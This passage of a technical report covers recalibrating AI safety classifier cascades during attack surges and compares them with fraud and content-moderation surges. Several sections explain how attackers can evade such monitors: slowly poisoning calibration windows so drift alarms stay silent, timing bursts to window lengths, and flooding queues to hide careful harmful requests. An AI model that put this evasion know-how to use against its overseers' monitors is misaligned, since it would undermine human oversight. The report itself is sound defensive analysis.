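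The provider starts by correcting the probabilities. The base rate has risen from 0.01% to 4.76%, so the prior correction adds about 6.2 to every request's log odds of being harmful.

If reviewers have labelled some of the new traffic, the provider should use those labels to adjust the old calibration rather than replace it. Sun and colleagues simulated a fall in the base rate from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 old labels and 100 new ones. Keeping the old calibration and correcting only the base rate gave a mean squared error of 0.0034 against the true probabilities. Recalibrating from scratch on the 100 new labels gave 0.051, which was worse than the 0.019 from changing nothing.

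The provider then has to set both thresholds together, because the first one determines which requests reach the second stage. In the quiet hour, 0.17% of escalated requests are harmful. During the wave, the share is 46% if the first threshold stays the same. If the provider raises the first threshold until escalations fill only 90% of the second stage's capacity, the share is 63%, because the change removes half of the harmless escalations but only 5% of the harmful ones. The second stage's log odds then need a correction of 6.9 instead of 6.2. A provider that used 6.2 at both stages would underestimate the odds of harm among escalated requests by about half.

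The table compares several pairs of thresholds during the wave. It assumes that scores at both stages follow normal distributions and that the two scores are unrelated among harmless requests and among harmful ones. The second stage can do 80,000 checks an hour, so the provider would see the misses and false blocks in the first two rows only if it added capacity.

| First threshold | Second threshold | Escalations per hour | Missed attacks per hour | False blocks per hour |
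|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 (old) | 2.36 (old) | 102,500 | 4,900 | 500 |
| 0.92 | 2.36 | 229,000 | 3,000 | 1,600 |
| 1.93 | 2.36 | 72,000 | 7,000 | 240 |
| 1.93 | 1.50 | 72,000 | 5,000 | 1,800 |
| 1.93 | 0.64 | 72,000 | 4,700 | 7,000 |

A higher base rate is normally a reason to lower a threshold, but lowering the first one here sends the second stage nearly three times the load it can handle. The settings in the fourth row work better because they move the two thresholds in opposite directions. They miss about as many attacks as the old settings would have with unlimited capacity, but make 1,300 more false blocks an hour. The settings in the last row follow the minimum-cost rule, on the assumption that the old second threshold was optimal, which implies that a miss is about 140 times as bad as a false block. Compared with the fourth row, they make 20 more false blocks for each extra attack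 they stop.

In practice, false blocks would probably be higher than the last three rows show, because the harmless requests that still get escalated are the ones that look most like attacks, and these are likely to be hard for the second stage to classify too.

Before releasing the new settings, the provider can test them on the past hour's stored scores. This works well when the first threshold goes up. When it goes down, the second stage has never scored the additional requests, so the provider has to run new checks on a sample of them while it has no spare capacity.

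A short trial on live traffic is still worthwhile. Six minutes on 5% of traffic covers about 5,000 harmless requests, and the fourth row's thresholds would block roughly nine of them. The trial can catch a gross error, such as a correction with the wrong sign, but nine blocked requests are too few to measure the false-positive rate. It also shows whether blocked attackers are retrying, which could push the load well above the forecast.

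### Adapting after every request

Online methods repeat this kind of update continuously. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed how to do this without any labels. The method starts from confusion-matrix inversion, which turns the classifier's verdict on each request into an estimate of the base rate. In the running example, a blocked request gives an estimate of 111% and any other request gives −0.06%. Neither is a possible base rate, but the average over many requests is correct as long as the detection and false-positive rates haven't changed.

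The paper tests three ways to use these noisy estimates. One averages them over the whole history, and another over a fixed window. The third, online gradient descent, keeps a current guess of the class shares and, after each case, moves it a small step in the direction that reduces the estimated error.

In one set of experiments, a classifier labelled 100,000 images while the mix shifted between 55% dogs and 55% cats. In another, a classifier sorted 58,437 computer science papers into 23 categories in order of submission. The table shows error rates in per cent. The "best fixed correction" is the single adjustment that would have worked best in hindsight.

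| Method | Images, gradual shift | Images, period of 1,000 | Images, period of 10,000 | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Best fixed correction | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 25.6 |
| Whole history | 10.4 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 25.6 |
| Window of 100 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 30.1 |
| Window of 1,000 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Window of 10,000 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 25.9 |
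| Gradient descent | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 25.7 |

The windows gave both the best and the worst results. A window as long as the period did badly because it kept averaging over the phase that had just ended, so an attacker who worked out a provider's window length could time bursts to match it. On the papers, the window of 100 did worse than not adapting, probably because 100 papers are too few to estimate 23 shares.

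Wu and colleagues recommend gradient descent as the most reliable method. It was never much worse than the best fixed correction. It was at most about half a percentage point better in the tests in the table, but more than one point better when the image mix alternated over longer and longer periods.

### What the regret bound promises

The recommendation also rests on a proof. Regret is the average error of the adapting classifier minus that of the best fixed correction. For gradient descent, its expected value satisfies

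regret ≤ L × √(2 ÷ T)

where T is the number of requests and L is the largest possible gradient, a measure of how sharply the error responds to the assumed class shares. The bound requires a pure prior shift and an error that is a convex function of those shares, which held approximately in the experiments. As T grows, the bound shrinks towards zero.

This bound guarantees little during a short wave of attacks. The provider in the example receives about 24 million requests a day. Even if L were only 1, the bound would allow about 6,900 more errors over the day than the best fixed correction makes. Attacks arrive at 833 a minute, so the system could miss every attack for the first eight minutes and still satisfy the bound.

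The best fixed correction is also a low standard. If the wave lasts one hour in a day, the average base rate is about 0.2%, and a correction for 0.2% is wrong both during the wave and in the quiet hours. The step size in the proof also shrinks as T grows, so a system tuned for a long period reacts more slowly. The error rate weights misses and false alarms equally, which few safety teams would accept.

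Later work, which Hu and Barria review, instead bounds "dynamic" regret, which compares the system with a standard that changes over time. But *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that dynamic regret controls only average performance, not performance at each step. It also shows that if shifts persist, total regret grows in proportion to time.

Hu and Barria's method does a fixed amount of work per request, no matter how many requests came before. On image data, its estimates of the class shares were up to 12% closer to the truth than those of earlier methods, as measured by KL divergence. The version that processes a whole batch at once was up to 40% closer.

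*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) describes a system that goes further by resetting the decision threshold after every case. In a test where the rare class jumped from 3% to 12% of cases, the system's estimate of that share caught up within 30 to 50 cases. The provider in the example receives that many requests in less than a fifth of a second.

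However, two parts of the method would cause problems when attacks are very rare. One of its signals is the share of recent cases that look more like the rare class than the common one. In the running example, about 5% of harmless requests have first-stage scores more typical of attacks, so this signal would be near 5% in the quiet hour, when the true base rate is 0.01%.

The other part is a safety limit, which in the tested configuration lets the estimated base rate move by at most two percentage points per case. That keeps changes small when the base rate is 12%, but at 0.01% a single very suspicious request could raise the estimate to 2%, which multiplies the odds by about 200. A provider should therefore limit the change in log odds per hour instead of the change in percentage points per request.

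Alsulaimawi also reports that the method did worse than confusion-matrix inversion once predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by about 20 percentage points on average, because errors in the probabilities fed back into the threshold. Alsulaimawi advises checking that the average difference is below five points before switching on the adaptation.

### Conformal prediction and where reweighting failed

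The methods so far adjust a probability. Conformal prediction instead produces a set of possible labels designed to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

To build the sets, the provider takes labelled calibration requests and records the probability the classifier gave each one's true label. Suppose that probability was at least 30% for nine requests out of ten. The provider then gives each new request every label with a probability of at least 30%. A request that is 95% likely to be harmful gets only the label "harmful". One that is 60% likely to be harmful gets both labels, which marks it as uncertain, and a cascade can escalate it. Coverage is the share of requests whose set contains the true label.

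The coverage guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the calibration requests, and then only on average over all traffic. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a system that labels everything harmless has 99.99% coverage and misses every attack.

A standard remedy for changed traffic is to reweight the calibration requests so that those most typical of the new traffic count most. The provider finds the weights by training a small classifier to distinguish calibration requests from new ones using their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. Calibration requests that the classifier scores as likely to be new get high weights.

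Leong tried this on four safety classifiers, with a target coverage of 90%, and the weights collapsed for three of them. Their embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and there were only 300 calibration prompts, so the small classifier could perfectly separate the calibration prompts from the new traffic. Every calibration prompt therefore got the same minimum weight. This made the reweighting have no effect, and the system gave no error message.

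Part of the problem occurs even without attacks. Leong randomly split ordinary prompts into two groups and trained the small classifier to tell them apart. For Text-Moderation, one of the safety classifiers, the small classifier reached 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on new prompts. It had learned noise, yet 30% of the weights still fell to the minimum.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage on a set of public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Leong did not test compression on the other kinds of shift. Even DeBERTa, the one classifier whose weights had not collapsed, gained only two percentage points on prompts with adversarial suffixes, compared with 39 on reworded prompts.

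The recovered coverage may also be less useful than it seems. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so no weighting of the calibration prompts could show how the classifier scores harmful ones. Coverage can rise just because more requests get both labels, and Leong did not measure how often that happened. A system that gave every request both labels would have 100% coverage and would send all its traffic to the second stage.

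### Paying for a few labels

The alternative is to obtain some labels. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that must choose, for each request, between making a prediction and asking for the true label. Its example is a cheap monitor that either decides alone or escalates to a person or a stronger model.

The algorithm keeps a list of candidate thresholds, each with a weight. It obtains labels for a small, randomly chosen share of requests. Each label shows how well every candidate would have done on that request, and the algorithm shifts weight towards the better ones. On all other requests, it picks a candidate at random according to the weights and receives no feedback on whether the prediction was right.

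The experiment used WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, with 14 classes: safe prompts and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier, trained only on plainly worded prompts, was 78.5% accurate on such prompts and 59.1% accurate on adversarial rewrites. The algorithm received labels for about 5% of prompts. At one setting on the rewrites, the sets held about three labels each and contained the true label 72% of the time. A rival method that received every label produced slightly smaller sets at the same coverage.

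The guarantee for this method is again an average over time:

expected coverage ≥ β − (2 × √(ln M) + 1) ÷ ∛T

where β is a target set by the provider, M is the number of candidate thresholds and T is the number of requests. With 32 candidates and the 6,404 rewrites, the last term is 25 percentage points, so a target of 75% guarantees only 50%. To bring the term down to five points, the provider in the running example would need about 48 minutes of traffic and 8,900 labels. People can't label that fast, so a model would have to do most of it. If a jailbreak fools that model too, the algorithm learns from wrong labels.

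The proof also assumes that the attacker fixes the whole stream of requests in advance. The attacker may know the classifier and the algorithm, but can't react to what the system does. The proof therefore doesn't cover someone who rewords a jailbreak after each refusal, which is the most realistic kind of attacker. Skalse and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Calibration windows that contain the attack

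Any method that learns from recent traffic will treat an attack as normal if its calibration window includes unlabelled attack traffic. A flag budget adapts to the attack within hours, and slower methods are still vulnerable to a more patient attacker.

Rubinstein and colleagues described the slow version of this attack in *ANTIDOTE* (2009), a study of a detector that regularly relearned the normal traffic patterns of an internet backbone. An attacker added slightly more junk traffic in each period, gradually shifting what the detector treated as normal until a real attack no longer stood out. The researchers called this "boiling frog" poisoning. Their defence was a detector based on robust statistics, which extreme data points influence less.

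The same thing can happen to the drift monitors from the previous section. Suppose the provider compares windows of 10,000 scores with the previous day's traffic and raises an alarm when the KS statistic exceeds 0.03, which almost never happens by chance. If an attacker adds two percentage points to the base rate every day, the statistic is about 0.018 each day. After a week, 14% of requests are attacks and the monitor has raised no alarm. If the provider instead compares each window with a fixed sample from before the attack, the statistic reaches 0.036 on the second day and triggers the alarm.

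A simple count of blocks would also expose this attacker if the cascade catches most of the attacks. The danger is greatest with a jailbreak that changes the first stage's scores a little but is rarely blocked.

### Defences and their costs

Leong's monitor used a frozen reference for this reason. But harmless traffic changes too, and an old reference eventually raises false alarms about new customers. The provider can update it safely by adding only traffic that is several weeks old and that reviewers have sampled for missed attacks. The provider should also keep the original reference and compare every new version with it, so that many small changes can't add up unnoticed.

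A limit on the size of each change slows the provider as much as it slows an attacker. If the log odds may change by at most 1 an hour, the correction of 6.2 takes more than six hours. A limit loose enough to let the provider respond to a sudden wave gives little protection against a patient attacker, so the provider needs a second limit on the total change since the last human review.

Human approval protects against both if the reviewer reads actual requests and not only a dashboard, but it delays the update. If the old thresholds stay in place and the overloaded second stage fails open on a random selection of requests, the cascade misses about 14,800 attacks an hour, compared with 5,000 after the update. Waiting half an hour for approval therefore lets about 4,900 more attacks through.

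### When to go back

Emergency settings are easy to leave on by accident. In a quiet hour, the thresholds in the fourth row of the table would catch 90% of attacks, the same share as the old thresholds, but cause 1,800 false blocks instead of 500. Leaving them on would add about 31,000 false blocks a day.

A fall in the number of blocks is not enough reason to return to the earlier settings, since the attackers may have found a jailbreak that works. The provider should first audit a few hundred random requests that the cascade let through. If a large share of them were attacks, the audit would very probably reveal it.

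It should then restore the thresholds it saved before the wave. Calculating new ones from the past day's traffic would include attack traffic in the calibration.

Attackers may pause and return, so it makes sense to wait before restoring the normal thresholds. Holding the emergency thresholds for six extra hours causes about 7,800 false blocks. If the provider restores the normal thresholds at once, the attackers return, and a person needs half an hour to approve the emergency thresholds again, the cascade misses about 4,900 attacks. With a 10% chance that the attackers return, waiting is worthwhile if a missed attack is at least 16 times as bad as a false block. That is surely true for weapons requests but probably not for mild insults.

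### Automatic or manual

Letting software make the change alone removes much of this delay, but the software may react to a false alarm or to an attacker who wants to trigger the change. With the fourth row's thresholds, a false alarm causes about 1,300 extra false blocks an hour. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false block, responding half an hour sooner to a real wave prevents as much harm as about 49,000 false blocks would cause. Automatic switching then does more good than harm even if only one alarm in 30 is real, provided that a person reviews each alarm within an hour. A false alarm does five times as much harm with the last row's thresholds, so switching to them requires much stronger evidence of an attack.

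Automation suits a few settings that the provider has prepared and tested while traffic is normal. Software can choose among them within seconds, and each can expire after a few hours unless someone renews it. Software should not apply new thresholds calculated from live traffic without a person's approval, because some of that traffic comes from the attacker. Changes to the reference sample should also need a person's approval, since they last longest and are the hardest to notice afterwards.

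## How payment fraud and content moderation teams handled surges

Payment companies and video platforms dealt with sudden waves of abuse long before AI providers did. Their cascades work much like those of AI providers, running lightweight automatic checks on everything and sending a small remainder to human reviewers. These companies have also published more than AI providers about what happened when traffic changed.

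### Card testing

Criminals who buy a list of stolen card numbers don't know which cards still work. In card testing, they use bots to try thousands of the numbers with very small payments, then sell the working cards or buy things with them. *Sharpening card fraud defenses in the age of risk* (Horn, 2025) describes a survey in which 48% of 90 fraud executives and risk leaders named card testing as a route to card fraud.

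A fraud cascade usually starts with fixed rules, such as a limit on how many cards one customer may try. A statistical model scores the payments that pass, and people review the doubtful ones. The human stage can be very small. PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026) describes a gift card exchange that used to manually review up to 18% of its orders. With custom models from a fraud-prevention company, that share fell to 0.25%. Chargebacks, payments that a bank reverses after the cardholder disputes them, fell from 0.53% to 0.29%.

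A single test payment gives the model little evidence of fraud. Sift's *Q2 2026 Digital Trust Index* (2026) describes a group that used one email address to try 94 cards in 390 food-delivery transactions, with an average value of $4.06. Each transaction could have been an ordinary food order, but the number of cards per email address reveals the group, much as near-identical prompts exposed the distillation campaigns against Anthropic.

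Between February and August 2022, a wave of card testing hit businesses that use Stripe, a payment processor. At the peak, Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. Its engineers cut the time to release an updated model from a day or two to an hour. They also added dozens of rate limiters, which cap how many requests Stripe accepts in a short period. These limiters blocked nearly 40 million tests that year.

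Stripe reports that the number of card-testing attacks that got through fell by half, while the share of legitimate payments it mistook for fraud did not rise. Stripe doesn't give the miss rate before or after, so it could have fallen from 10% to 5% or from 60% to 30%. Stripe also had to create training labels, because card networks don't identify which payments were tests.

The Stack reports that a later Stripe model improved detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at Stripe, said the detection rate rose from 59% to 97%. The share of attacks missed therefore fell from 41% to 3%, a much larger relative change than the 64% gain in detection.

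Attackers have also adapted by making only a few card-testing attempts at each of thousands of shops and routing them through home internet connections, according to Shopify, whose software runs online shops. A single shop sees nothing unusual, but Shopify can compare activity across all of them. It reported in June 2026 that its model blocks about 90% of card testing on guest checkouts, and that banks approved 13% more of the shops' legitimate sales as a result. Shopify says the model doesn't harm honest buyers, but it publishes no false-positive rate.

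The higher approval rate matters because banks grow suspicious of a shop that sends them many bad cards. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* warns that banks may keep declining the shop's honest customers after the attack has stopped. An attack on a shop can therefore raise false positives in the banks' classifiers for months.

### Limits that follow the traffic

A fixed limit on payments per hour is either too loose at night or too tight during a sale. Fraud teams can instead compare traffic with a moving baseline, such as the same hour in recent weeks. But a moving baseline based only on volume doesn't work on Black Friday. The table shows three hours at a hypothetical shop. In the third, bots add 3,000 test payments, 90% of which fail.

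| Hour | Payments | Declined payments | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Holiday rush | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |
| Card testing | 4,000 | 2,750 | 69% |

A limit of three times the usual volume would stop the holiday shoppers as well as the bots, and so would a limit of three times the usual 50 declined payments. The share of payments declined separates the two cases, but it's less useful against a small attack hidden in a large rush. If the 3,000 tests arrived among 100,000 legitimate payments, the share would rise only from 5% to about 7.5%.

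Legitimate software can also raise the share of traffic that appears adversarial. According to Stripe's guide, a business that retries many failed subscription payments at once can look like a card tester.

Visa sets limits on "enumeration", its term for card testing and guessing card numbers, using both a share and a count. According to Visa's 2025 fact sheet, a merchant exceeds the limits when enumeration makes up at least 20% of its authorisation attempts in a month and totals at least 300,000 attempts. Visa uses its own detection system to determine which attempts count, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program* by the processor Checkout.com.

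The minimum count keeps small shops from being flagged for one bad day, and the minimum share does the same for large shops that always attract some testing. Both can also miss heavy testing. A shop with ten million attempts a month, for example, could have 1.9 million tests without reaching 20%. These limits determine when a merchant's bank has to act, but a monthly figure comes far too late to stop an attack in progress.

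### Why a holiday rush is the reverse of an attack wave

From Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2025, Stripe processed 578 million transactions and prevented 24.6 million attempted frauds, according to its *Preparing for peak shopping season 2026* (2026). For the same four days a year earlier, Stripe (2024) reported 465 million transactions and 20.9 million prevented frauds. Prevented frauds rose by 18% but fell from 4.5 to 4.3 per 100 transactions because legitimate shopping grew faster.

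In a group of retailers that Stripe analysed, spending over the 2025 weekend reached nearly four times its typical level, while the value of fraud was 1.7 times what it typically is. If spending stayed that high for all four days, fraud made up less than half its usual share of spending.

The other evidence is mostly consistent with this. American Banker's *Bots and gift card theft drive holiday fraud surge* cites figures for Thanksgiving week in 2024, when payments were 27% above a typical week and fraud attempts were 21% above, so fraud attempts were a smaller share of payments than usual. The smaller share doesn't mean that fraud was declining, since LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Cybercrime Report* (2026) found that the global attack rate rose by 8% in 2025.

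Blocked fraud is also an unreliable measure of attempted fraud. Over the same 2025 weekend, Visa (2025) blocked 144% more suspected fraud than the year before, compared with Stripe's 18%. The two companies see different payments, but their filters may also have changed. Stricter rules at retailers might partly explain the rise in suspected fraud in Britain during the 2023 holidays, according to TransUnion's *Suspected Fraudulent E-commerce Transactions 117% Higher in the UK During the Holidays*.

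Holiday traffic can overload a safety cascade even without a wave of attacks. Suppose harmless traffic in the running example rises fourfold, to four million requests an hour, and attacks rise from 100 to 170. The base rate falls by more than half, but the first stage escalates about 220,000 requests an hour, almost three times what the second stage can check. If the second stage could check them all, precision would fall from 15% to 7%. A provider would be wrong to tighten its thresholds in response to the fourfold rise in blocks.

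Some surges, such as Black Friday, come on known dates, so retailers can buy capacity and collect reference traffic beforehand. AI providers can do the same for their own launches.

### Alert budgets and late labels

Fraud researchers have studied two constraints that most classifier benchmarks leave out. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and the correct labels for all the other payments arrive weeks later.

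*Credit Card Fraud Detection: A Realistic Modeling and a Novel Learning Strategy* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) models how a bank finds out which card payments were fraudulent. It uses more than 75 million real transactions from three years, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. In the model, investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards and quickly learn whether those payments were fraud. The bank learns about the rest only when customers dispute a payment, and it treats a payment as legitimate if nobody has disputed it after a certain time.

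The quick labels are few and come only from payments the classifier had flagged. The late labels are numerous and more representative, but old. The researchers found that training one classifier on each kind and combining their scores worked better than training a single classifier on everything. In the pooled data, the late labels outweigh the quick ones, which contain the most recent information about the cases investigators see.

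Late labels are especially harmful in a surge. If customers take a month to dispute payments, a two-week wave is over before most of its labels arrive. Until then, the new fraud looks legitimate in the records, and a model retrained on those records learns to approve it. Horn reports that 60% of fraud leaders learn of a data breach only after fraud losses have begun.

A fraud ratio can mislead when labels arrive late. Visa divides a merchant's fraud reports and disputes by its settled transactions. Since April 2026, it has considered a ratio of 1.5% excessive in most of its large markets if the merchant has at least 1,500 reports and disputes a month. Suppose a shop's December disputes all arrive in January, when it makes half as many sales. If Visa counts disputes in the month they arrive, the shop's ratio will be twice what it would have been in December, even though fraud did not increase.

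*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the *Bank Account Fraud* datasets, which let researchers test classifiers on a changing fraud rate. Each of the six datasets has a million synthetic bank account applications, generated from a real bank's data and spread over eight months. The monthly share of fraud varies between 0.85% and 1.5%. At the 5% false-positive rate that the paper uses for evaluation, a model that caught half of the fraud would have a precision of about 8% in the month with the lowest fraud rate and 13% in the month with the highest.

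The base rate changes less than twofold over the eight months, compared with more than 400-fold in the running example, where attacks rise from 100 to 50,000 an hour. Good results on these datasets therefore show that a classifier can handle seasonal change, which is much easier than handling an attack wave.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues used one of the datasets to study how to assign cases to analysts. Their method estimates how likely each analyst is to be wrong about each case, then divides the whole batch among the analysts and the classifier to minimize expected cost without exceeding anyone's capacity. With teams of nine simulated analysts, it lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives.

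An 8.4% saving is worthwhile on an ordinary day but small when a surge multiplies the number of cases. Assigning cases differently cannot raise the limit on how much a fixed flag budget can catch. The simulated analysts' abilities also stayed constant, while real people's judgement changes with what they see.

### How reviewers' judgement changes

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. The images were no harder when tools were rarer, but people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and become less willing to report that they have found something.

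Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found what looks like the opposite effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They showed people dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rare, people started to call purple ones blue, and warnings and payments didn't prevent this. The same happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare. When the researchers made blue dots more common, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

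Feedback explains at least part of the difference. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues had people perform similar tasks with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct. People missed more of the rare targets when they got feedback, as in Wolfe's experiment, and widened their idea of the target when they didn't, as in Levari's.

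Safety reviewers see extreme changes in prevalence. In the running example, 15% of blocked requests are harmful in the quiet hour, compared with 99% during a wave of 50,000 attacks. A reviewer who gets quick feedback may start to approve every block, including the wrong ones. A reviewer who gets no feedback may compare a borderline request with the flagrant ones around it and decide that it's harmless. Nobody has tested either prediction on safety reviewers, and classifying text is a different task from spotting tools or judging colours.

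A provider can insert cases with known answers into the queue to check whether a reviewer's standard has shifted. Balancing the queue would take a lot of work, since 99 harmful cases and one harmless case would require 98 more harmless ones. But in a 2007 study of simulated luggage screening, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced the misses that followed. Short sessions on a balanced set of known cases might therefore be enough to keep a reviewer's standard steady.

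### The PayPal failure of August 2025

In late August 2025, a fraud filter at PayPal stopped working, and German banks had to deal with the suspicious debits it would have removed. PayPal collects money for many purchases by direct debit, instructing the customer's bank to pay. *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*, a Reuters account published by Business Recorder, draws partly on a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* report that banks had flagged millions of suspicious debits and stopped payments worth more than €10 billion. A banking source gave Reuters a vaguer range, from hundreds of millions of euros to billions.

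PayPal said it had fixed a temporary service interruption. Germany's savings banks association confirmed that unauthorised debits had reached banks. TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* lists Bayerische Landesbank, Hessische Landesbank and DZ-Bank among the banks that reportedly stopped PayPal's debits.

The most detailed analysis is KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), which doesn't name PayPal but describes the same events. By its account, the filters were off from Friday evening to Monday morning, and a few of the debits that went through were for several hundred million euros each. The banks' own monitoring checked for unusual behaviour by individual customers, but had no effective rule for a sudden rise in volume from one large sender or for absurdly large retail payments. Many banks also don't review alerts at weekends,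 so the full extent became visible only on Monday evening.

The banks had set their rules using traffic that PayPal had already filtered. When the filter failed, the share of bad debits reaching the banks rose without attackers having to change anything. If the filter normally removed 95% of bad debits, its failure would have multiplied the number reaching the banks by 20, even if the total number of bad debits stayed the same.

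A safety cascade has the same weakness because its second stage receives only what the first stage escalates. A company that builds on another provider's model may similarly rely on that provider's filters. Anyone who relies on an upstream filter should know what the unfiltered traffic looks like and test their own checks on it. In the running example, if the first stage escalated everything, the second stage would receive a million requests an hour, more than 12 times its capacity.

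Once the banks noticed the problem, they blocked all of PayPal's debits, including legitimate ones. The block was crude but quick, and it stopped the losses while delaying payments to merchants. A rule that compared each sender's volume and largest amounts with its own history would probably have triggered an alert on Friday night, but someone would have had to be there to act on it. It is unclear from public accounts how much of the blocked money was connected to fraud.

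### YouTube and Facebook after Christchurch

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. Copies spread across the internet within hours. In *Update on New Zealand* (2019), Facebook wrote that it had removed 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked at upload. Up to 300,000 videos, or one in five, therefore appeared on the site before Facebook removed them.

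Matching software can easily block exact copies of a known video. But people added logos, changed the size or filmed their screens, and Facebook later counted more than 800 visually distinct versions of one video. Copied jailbreaks vary in the same way.

Facebook's classifier had also failed to flag the original stream. In a further post, Guy Rosen, a vice-president at the company, explained that such events were too rare to provide much training data. Lowering the threshold would have produced more false alarms. Rosen wrote that if the system flagged thousands of streams of violent video games, reviewers might miss the real attack among them, which is the same argument Axelsson made about intrusion alarms.

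In the *Washington Post* article *Inside YouTube's struggles to shut down video of the New Zealand shooting* (2019), Dwoskin and Timberg describe how YouTube responded when copies of the video arrived as fast as one a second. Normally, software sent suspected violations to human reviewers. YouTube's managers skipped that step and let the software block the videos directly, knowing that this would also remove some legitimate news reports. They also temporarily disabled the option to search for recent uploads.

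This was the right kind of emergency setting. After the attack, a matching video was very likely a copy, and waiting for human review would have given each one time to spread. The setting applied only to footage of one event, so the videos it wrongly blocked were news clips about the shooting, not ordinary uploads. YouTube could restore those clips a day later with limited harm.

### YouTube's reliance on automation in 2020

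A year later, in March 2020, YouTube lost much of its second stage, human review, when the pandemic closed its reviewers' offices. There was no corresponding surge in abuse. The company announced that software would remove more videos without human review. It also said it would generally not issue strikes, penalties that can lead to a channel's closure, for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident of a violation.

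YouTube published the results in August in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) and its regular transparency report.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | about 25% | about 50% |

The company wrote that it had to choose between removing too little content and removing too much, and that it chose to remove too much. It accepted more wrongful removals in areas such as child safety and violent extremism, where it considered missed violations most serious. It also added staff to handle appeals.

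Successful appeals rose about fourfold, from roughly 41,000 to 160,000, while removals not quite doubled. Reversals were 1.4% of all removals in the second quarter, which is a minimum for the error rate because fewer than 3% of removals were appealed. The 50% success rate among appeals is surely too high an estimate for the other removals, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. The true share of wrongful removals could be anywhere between these two figures.

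In September 2020, the *Financial Times* reported that YouTube was bringing back more human moderators because its automated system had removed too much. For six months, the company had accepted more wrongful removals in order to catch more violations, but it would not accept them permanently. It limited the harm to uploaders by withholding strikes. An AI provider that blocks requests without human review during an overload could similarly leave those blocks out of its count towards a ban until someone has checked them.

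### Surges as cover for other attacks

Attackers sometimes create a surge to distract the defenders. On 24 December 2012, thieves began moving money out of the accounts of Ascent Builders, a construction company in California. Soon afterwards, junk traffic flooded the website of the company's bank, Bank of the West. The security journalist Brian Krebs described the theft of about $900,000 in *DDoS Attack on Bank Hid $900,000 Cyberheist* (2013).

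The timing alone can't prove that the thieves ordered the flood. But three days earlier, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, had warned that some groups were flooding banks to divert their resources while committing fraud or stealing information.

A flood like this works even if none of it gets past the filters, because it occupies the people and machines that would otherwise notice the real attack. Against a safety cascade, an attacker could send thousands of crude requests for hacking tools along with a few careful ones about pathogens. If both kinds share a queue, the crude requests delay or crowd out checks on the careful ones.

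Reserving capacity by subject prevents this. Suppose biology normally accounts for 5,000 escalations an hour in the running example. If the provider reserves 8,000 of the 80,000 hourly checks for biology, a flood of cybersecurity requests can't use them up, though the cybersecurity queue fills a little earlier. Analysts' time should be reserved too, with at least one analyst still reading unrelated alerts during a wave.

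### Where the comparison with fraud breaks down

Fraud teams eventually learn about many of their mistakes because cardholders have a reason to report strange payments and banks have to keep records. Someone who gets a harmful answer from a language model has no reason to complain, and the provider may never learn what the person did with it, so the training method that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues developed has no direct equivalent for these misses. Random audits can replace some of the missing labels, but they only show that an answer was harmful, not whether it led to any harm.

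The second big difference is that businesses can estimate the cost of their mistakes in dollars. Sift puts the average cost of wrongly blocking a customer at $135, ranging from $24 in food delivery to $496 in digital commerce. These are a vendor's estimates, but a business can check them against its own sales. If a food-delivery company loses $40 on a missed fraud and $24 on a wrongly blocked customer, it should block an order when the chance of fraud exceeds 24 ÷ (24 + 40), or about 38%.

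This calculation isn't possible when losses come from very rare disasters. Suppose one in a million missed requests contributes to a disaster that costs $10 billion. The average miss costs $10,000. But a provider could miss 100,000 requests, about 20 hours' worth in a wave of 50,000 attacks an hour, and still have a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. Judging by its records, misses would seem to cost almost nothing. For such subjects, the provider has to set the cost of a miss from an outside assessment of the threat, and a long run without incidents is weak evidence for lowering it.

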